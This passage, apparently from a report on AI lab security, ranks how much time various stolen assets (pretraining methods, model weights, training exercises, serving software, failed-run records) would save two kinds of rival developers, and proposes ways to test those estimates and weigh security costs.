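| Tested exercises and reward designs | 2× compute | 1 | 8 | 6 | 4.6 |
| New pretraining method | 1.5× compute | 2 | 9 | 12 | 2.7 |
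| Serving software | 1.4× compute | 2 | 6 | 9 | 2.3 |
| Weights of an unreleased model | 1.3× research speed | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Records of failed large experiments | 1.2× compute | 0.5 | 12 | 9 | 1.2 |

The pretraining method ranks first for the competitor because it helps most in big runs. The developer short of chips gets only half that gain and benefits more from exercises, which it can use at its own scale. Records of large failures help the competitor avoid wasted runs that would be too large for the smaller developer to attempt.

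Neither ranking is stable, because changing a single assumption can move an asset from the top to the bottom, or nearly from the bottom to the top.

| Recipient | Changed assumption | Months saved | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-rich competitor | It would have found the pretraining method in two months, not four | 3.0 → 1.0 | First to third |
| Compute-rich competitor | The weights make research 3 times as fast | 0.6 → 1.7 | Last to third |
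| Developer short of chips | Its model is too weak to learn from the exercises for the first four months | 4.6 → 1.0 | First to last |
| Developer short of chips | The pretraining method gives the full threefold gain at its scale | 2.7 → 7.0 | Second to first |
| Developer short of chips | The weights make research 3 times as fast | 1.8 → 5.3 | Fourth to first |
| Developer short of chips | The serving software suits different chips and takes eight months to adapt | 2.3 → 0 | Third to last |

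The weights never rank first for the competitor, however much they speed up research. The competitor would have an equally good model in three months and needs half a month to set up the stolen one, so it can save at most 2.5 months. For the developer short of chips, the weights rank above the exercises once they make research about 2.4 times as fast. A company worried about both recipients would therefore learn more from working out how far behind each one is than from refining its estimate of the model's usefulness.

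Single figures can give a false impression of precision, so a company should enter a range for each input and calculate the ranking many times with values drawn from those ranges. An asset that comes first in 90% of the draws clearly deserves attention. If two assets each come first about half the time, the company doesn't know which matters more.

Even a reliable ranking isn't enough to decide how to divide a security budget. Suppose a protective measure slows the owner's research by 2%, which is about 0.24 months of lost progress a year. If the measure guards the pretraining method against the competitor, it has to reduce the yearly chance of theft by at least 8 percentage points to make up for that loss. For the weights, which would save that competitor only 0.6 months, the reduction would have to be 42 points, though preventing misuse might still justify the measure.

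The answer can also differ for a company and its country. Situational Awareness uses the example of security that slows research by 10%. A company that adopted it alone might fall behind its domestic competitors, but if every American company adopted it, the country could keep more of its lead than if foreign rivals copied everything.

### Testing the scores

The most direct test is to time people who don't know the secret. A company could form two teams from employees who have never worked on the method, give both the same compute, public papers and starting model, and give only one team the internal documents. Both would try to reach the same test score. The difference in their finishing times estimates how much time the documents save, and the setup time of the team with the documents gives a value for $a$. If the team without them hasn't found an equivalent method by the end of a three-month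 trial, $D$ is probably more than three months for people like them.

Two teams aren't enough, because one may be better than the other. If finishing times typically vary by 30% of the average, a company would need about 23 teams with the documents and 23 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% saving in time. No company will assign that many researchers to repeat work it has already done. A company could reduce the number by having each team attempt two problems, one with the documents and one without.

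AI agents make larger trials affordable. A company could give the same problem to 50 copies of an agent with the stolen material and 50 without it, provided the company hadn't trained the agent on its internal documents. The results would apply best to rivals that rely on similar agents. They would be of little use for judging methods that work only in very large runs, which nobody could afford to repeat 100 times.

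Scores that depend on judgement need a different check. Two panels could score the same assets separately, as Donatelli did when comparing definitions. A large disagreement would show that the instructions are too vague. The panels should include both security staff and researchers who know what rivals can do.

A company can also test its estimates of $D$ by recording the probability that another developer will publish or release an equivalent of each secret within six months, then checking how many equivalents appear. If it gives 30 secrets a 70% chance each and competitors match only 10, it has been underestimating how long its secrets last. If they match 28, it has been overestimating, or some of the secrets have leaked.
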